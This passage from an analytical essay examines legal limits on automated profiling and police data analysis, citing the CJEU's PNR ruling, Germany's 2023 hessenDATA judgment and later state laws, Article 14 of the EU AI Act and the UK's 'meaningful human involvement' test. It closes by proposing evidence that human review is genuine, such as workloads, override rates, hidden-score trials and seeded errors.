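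European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, criticised the result in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, arguing that an error rate of five in six should have been enough to show that the method is unsuitable. But a precision of one in six is unremarkable when real cases are rare, and can be worthwhile if reviews are quick and the cases serious. EDRi's case would be stronger if it relied on the missing figures for outcomes and recall. The judges mentioned that the system could miss people but had no estimate of how many.

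### Why the software may not teach itself

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The CJEU took this to exclude self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review.

The judges relied on a practical reason as well as the wording. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, a reviewer has nothing to check. They feared that such technology would make the individual review redundant and deprive passengers of the chance to show in court that a match was discriminatory. The Advocate General, who advises the judges, had made the same point, according to EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*. The Dutch benefits officials were in the position the judges wanted to avoid, because they had to check files without knowing why the model had selected them.

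It is less certain whether the ruling excludes a model that learns from past data and then stays fixed until staff approve a new version. Such a model does not change its own criteria, so the wording seems to allow it. But a fixed neural network can be as hard to understand as one that keeps learning, so the judges' practical reason would apply to it too, though hardly to an explainable model like Amsterdam's Smart Check. The most sensible reading is that a unit may use machine learning to suggest criteria, as long as people examine them, keep them fixed and can explain each match.

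Passengers do not see the criteria during the administrative procedure, since a smuggler could use them to avoid detection. But passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to go to court. An authority might, for example, tell a passenger that the program checks for unusual routes without telling her which routes count as unusual.

### Why merging police data is an intrusion in itself

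In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws that let police in the states of Hesse and Hamburg link their separate databases and search them together. Hesse's police were already doing this thousands of times a year through hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir's Gotham. Hamburg's police had not yet used this power.

The Federal Constitutional Court found that such a search intrudes on people's rights even before an officer acts on it, and even though the police already hold the data. According to the court's press release on the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the analysis uses data for purposes other than the one for which the police collected them, and it produces knowledge that was in none of the databases.

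A woman might have reported a burglary, witnessed a car accident and once shared a flat with a man who later sold drugs. Three police files mention her, and none suggests that she did anything wrong. Linking them might show that her car was near two of the man's deals. The judges warned that such software can come close to producing a full profile "with just one click", and that it can turn innocent people into suspects. A careful officer may clear the woman in five minutes and so prevent a wrongful search or arrest. But this human review does not undo the intrusion, because the police have already put together a picture of her life.

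The judges accepted that the analysis can find signs of serious crimes that officers would otherwise miss, particularly when time is short. They did not ban it, but made the conditions for using it depend on how much it can reveal. An analysis intrudes more deeply if it covers more data, uses more open-ended methods, makes more errors, is more likely to discriminate, or makes its links harder to retrace.

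| What the law allows the police to do | When they may do it |
|---|---|
| Analyse broad data with far-reaching methods | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or something equally weighty |
| Carry out a less intrusive analysis | An identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or a lower threshold if the interests are especially weighty |
| Learn only what officers could realistically find out by slower manual work | The ordinary limits on reusing data may be enough |

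An "identifiable danger" (*konkretisierte Gefahr*) requires facts that already point to a particular kind of harm and to the people likely to be involved, even if the harm is not imminent. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg fell far short of this standard. They set almost no limits on data or methods, and they allowed analysis as a precaution against future crimes. Their wording also covered self-learning systems and predictions of how dangerous a person is. Hesse argued that its police started an analysis only after an actual or suspected crime, but the judges found this insufficient because the practice did not require an identifiable danger either. The judges also considered it irrelevant that the technology for unlimited analysis did not yet exist, because they were judging what the laws permitted.

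Hamburg's law was void immediately. Hesse could keep using hessenDATA until the end of September 2023 under interim rules. Those rules required officers to have facts that suggested a particularly serious crime and a reason to expect similar crimes that would endanger life or the state. In each case, they had to explain in writing why these conditions were met and why the chosen data were suitable. They also had to leave out data from bugged homes, phone taps, undercover officers and similar sources. These requirements were far stricter than the purpose field in the Los Angeles police's version of Gotham.

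### German law since 2023

The ruling led to more police data analysis, not less. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of new laws at federal and state level, as lawmakers treated the judges' conditions as instructions for drafting. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), the civil liberties group behind the original complaints, has challenged several of them. According to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, the cases stood as follows in mid-2026:

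| State | Law and software | Constitutional complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | Revised law of 2023, hessenDATA (Gotham) | Filed June 2024, pending |
| Bavaria | Article 61a of the police law, VeRA (Gotham) | Filed July 2025, pending |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Law extensively amended in late 2025, DAR (Gotham) | Filed October 2022; the court declined to hear it in February 2026 |

GFF filed the North Rhine-Westphalia complaint against the old version of the law, three years before the amendments, so the judges' refusal to hear it does not mean that they approved the new one. GFF says that Bavaria's police used VeRA for at least a year without any legal basis. In *Black box Palantir*, it objects that the platform links people who have never been suspects and has no protection against discrimination. GFF is a party to these cases, so its descriptions of the laws are also its legal arguments.

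In an opinion on the case, the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association, argues that Hesse's revised law still leaves open which data the police may process, which methods they may use and what kinds of result the system may produce. If that is right, whoever configures the software makes these choices, although the judges wanted lawmakers to set the main limits or at least require the police to publish theirs.

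Other states have followed. In September 2025, Baden-Württemberg's government proposed a law to bring unconnected police data together on one platform (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Gesetz zur Einführung einer automatisierten Datenanalyse und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2025). A parliamentary committee recommended it a month later. Experts opposed a similar law in Saxony-Anhalt, the German news site Netzpolitik reports in *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*.

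The federal government wants the same powers for the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. The Bundestag news item *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still described them as planned on 20 October 2026. GFF (2026) warned in April that the drafts would allow the use of Gotham without any rules to protect sensitive police data from errors. Rohrbach's *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (2026) adds that the bills do not address human control, discrimination or how people can go to court.

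German lawyers disagree about what more careful drafting could achieve. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, think lawmakers could make the intrusion much milder by choosing which databases to include, and do not understand why lawmakers have used this option so little. Excluding witnesses and victims, for instance, would keep the woman in the example above out of most searches. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, considers the permanent pool of data unconstitutional even before it is analysed, because the laws set no time limit and no threshold for putting people's data into it. His argument goes further than the 2023 ruling, which dealt mainly with the conditions for analysis. If the judges accept it in the pending cases, strict rules about who may search would no longer be enough to make a platform like hessenDATA constitutional.

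### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used for policing, border control, welfare and credit scoring. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

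Article 14 names automation bias, which is an advance, but its duty to make overseers aware of the bias is a weak remedy. A supplier could meet much of this duty with a training course and an on-screen warning. The article does not require anyone to show that overseers catch a certain share of errors, and experiments with human oversight give little reason to assume that they will.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each reviewer rejects 70% of false matches and confirms 90% of true ones. If their mistakes were independent, both would accept only 9% of the false matches (0.3 × 0.3) and 81% of the true ones (0.9 × 0.9). But they look at the same blurred picture and will often make the same mistake, so the second review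 helps less than these figures suggest. It helps even less if the second reviewer knows what the first one decided, which the requirement to verify separately should prevent.

The two-person rule has a large exception for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which applies where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. These authorities are the most likely to use such systems, and a wrong match by one of them can lead to an arrest.

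Pfeffer (2026) concludes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that police data analysis tools will usually count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. That is probably right for tools that profile people, because the Act does not let suppliers exempt such tools as merely preparatory. But the Act covers only software that infers something from its input, so ordinary searches and map queries in Gotham may fall outside it. The German constitutional limits apply either way, because they depend on what the police learn, not the technique they use.

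Most of these rules do not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for policing or credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. Until these dates, people must rely mainly on data protection law and national constitutions.

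### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

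In the EU, a significant decision that counts as automated is forbidden unless an exception applies. In the UK, such a decision is generally allowed if the organisation informs the person, lets them comment on and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The UK keeps stricter limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. British organisations therefore have less reason to pretend that a person decided, since admitting that a decision was automated usually means they must provide safeguards rather than abandon the system.

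The two tests can also lead to different results. A loan officer might spend ten minutes reading each application and still refuse 98% of the people with low scores. Under SCHUFA, the score may well count as the decision, because a low score almost always leads to a refusal. A British regulator could reasonably find that the officer's involvement was meaningful, because she studied the file and was free to disagree with the score. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it.

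Under the European test, an officer can appear to be obeying the score when they simply agree with it, as a good officer usually will if the score is accurate. An officer can also seem to influence the decision under the British test by spending ten minutes reading, though this proves little if they never dare to depart from the score.

### What could prove that review was real

A signature or a policy requiring review proves almost nothing about the quality of the review. When the European Commission examined passenger screening, it found that every member state required review of matches. It judged the practice by the design of computer systems and by internal procedures, which show that a person had to confirm each match but not how well anyone did so. Three countries had not correctly adopted all the rules on what their logs must record.

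Workload is a better starting point because it can at least show when careful review was impossible. If a country has 50 million passengers a year and ten reviewers who each work 1,600 hours, the software would flag 295,000 passengers at the 2019 rate, leaving about three and a quarter minutes for each. That may be enough to compare dates of birth, but not to investigate a strange itinerary. A unit with that workload could not credibly claim to have examined every itinerary in depth.

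Override rates are useful too, and SCHUFA makes them legally important. Reviewers who discard four in five matches are clearly not approving everything. But a high rate does not show that they discarded the right people, and a low one may simply mean that the software is good. To tell these apart, an organisation could hide the score from reviewers in a random share of cases:

influence of the score = share refused when reviewers see a low score − share refused when the low score is hidden

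If a bank's staff refuse 98% of low-scoring applicants when they see the score and 60% when they don't, the score accounts for 38 refusals per 100 low-scoring applicants. If they refuse 95% without seeing it, they would have reached nearly the same result on their own, and "draws strongly" would be a poor description of how they use the score. A score can also change which cases staff pick without changing how many, as it did in the Colorado hotline trial, so comparing totals is not enough.

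Seeded test cases, like those in airport X-ray screening, would show more directly whether reviewers catch mistakes. A regulator could copy old files, add deliberate errors such as another person's debts or a namesake's watch-list entry, and compare the share of errors that each office's reviewers catch.

Written reasons are most convincing when they record something the software did not supply, such as a call to an applicant's employer. The organisation should also be able to name cases where a reviewer's objection changed the result and the change stood. If supervisors reverse every override, reviewers have no real authority, however carefully they work.

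The person affected can obtain hardly any of this evidence, but the GDPR requires the organisation to show that it handles personal data lawfully. A bank that relies on human review to stay outside Article 22 should therefore have to produce its workloads, override rates and test results when a regulator asks. The CJEU has not yet specified how much of this it would accept as proof, or how often a reviewer must disagree before a score stops being the decision.
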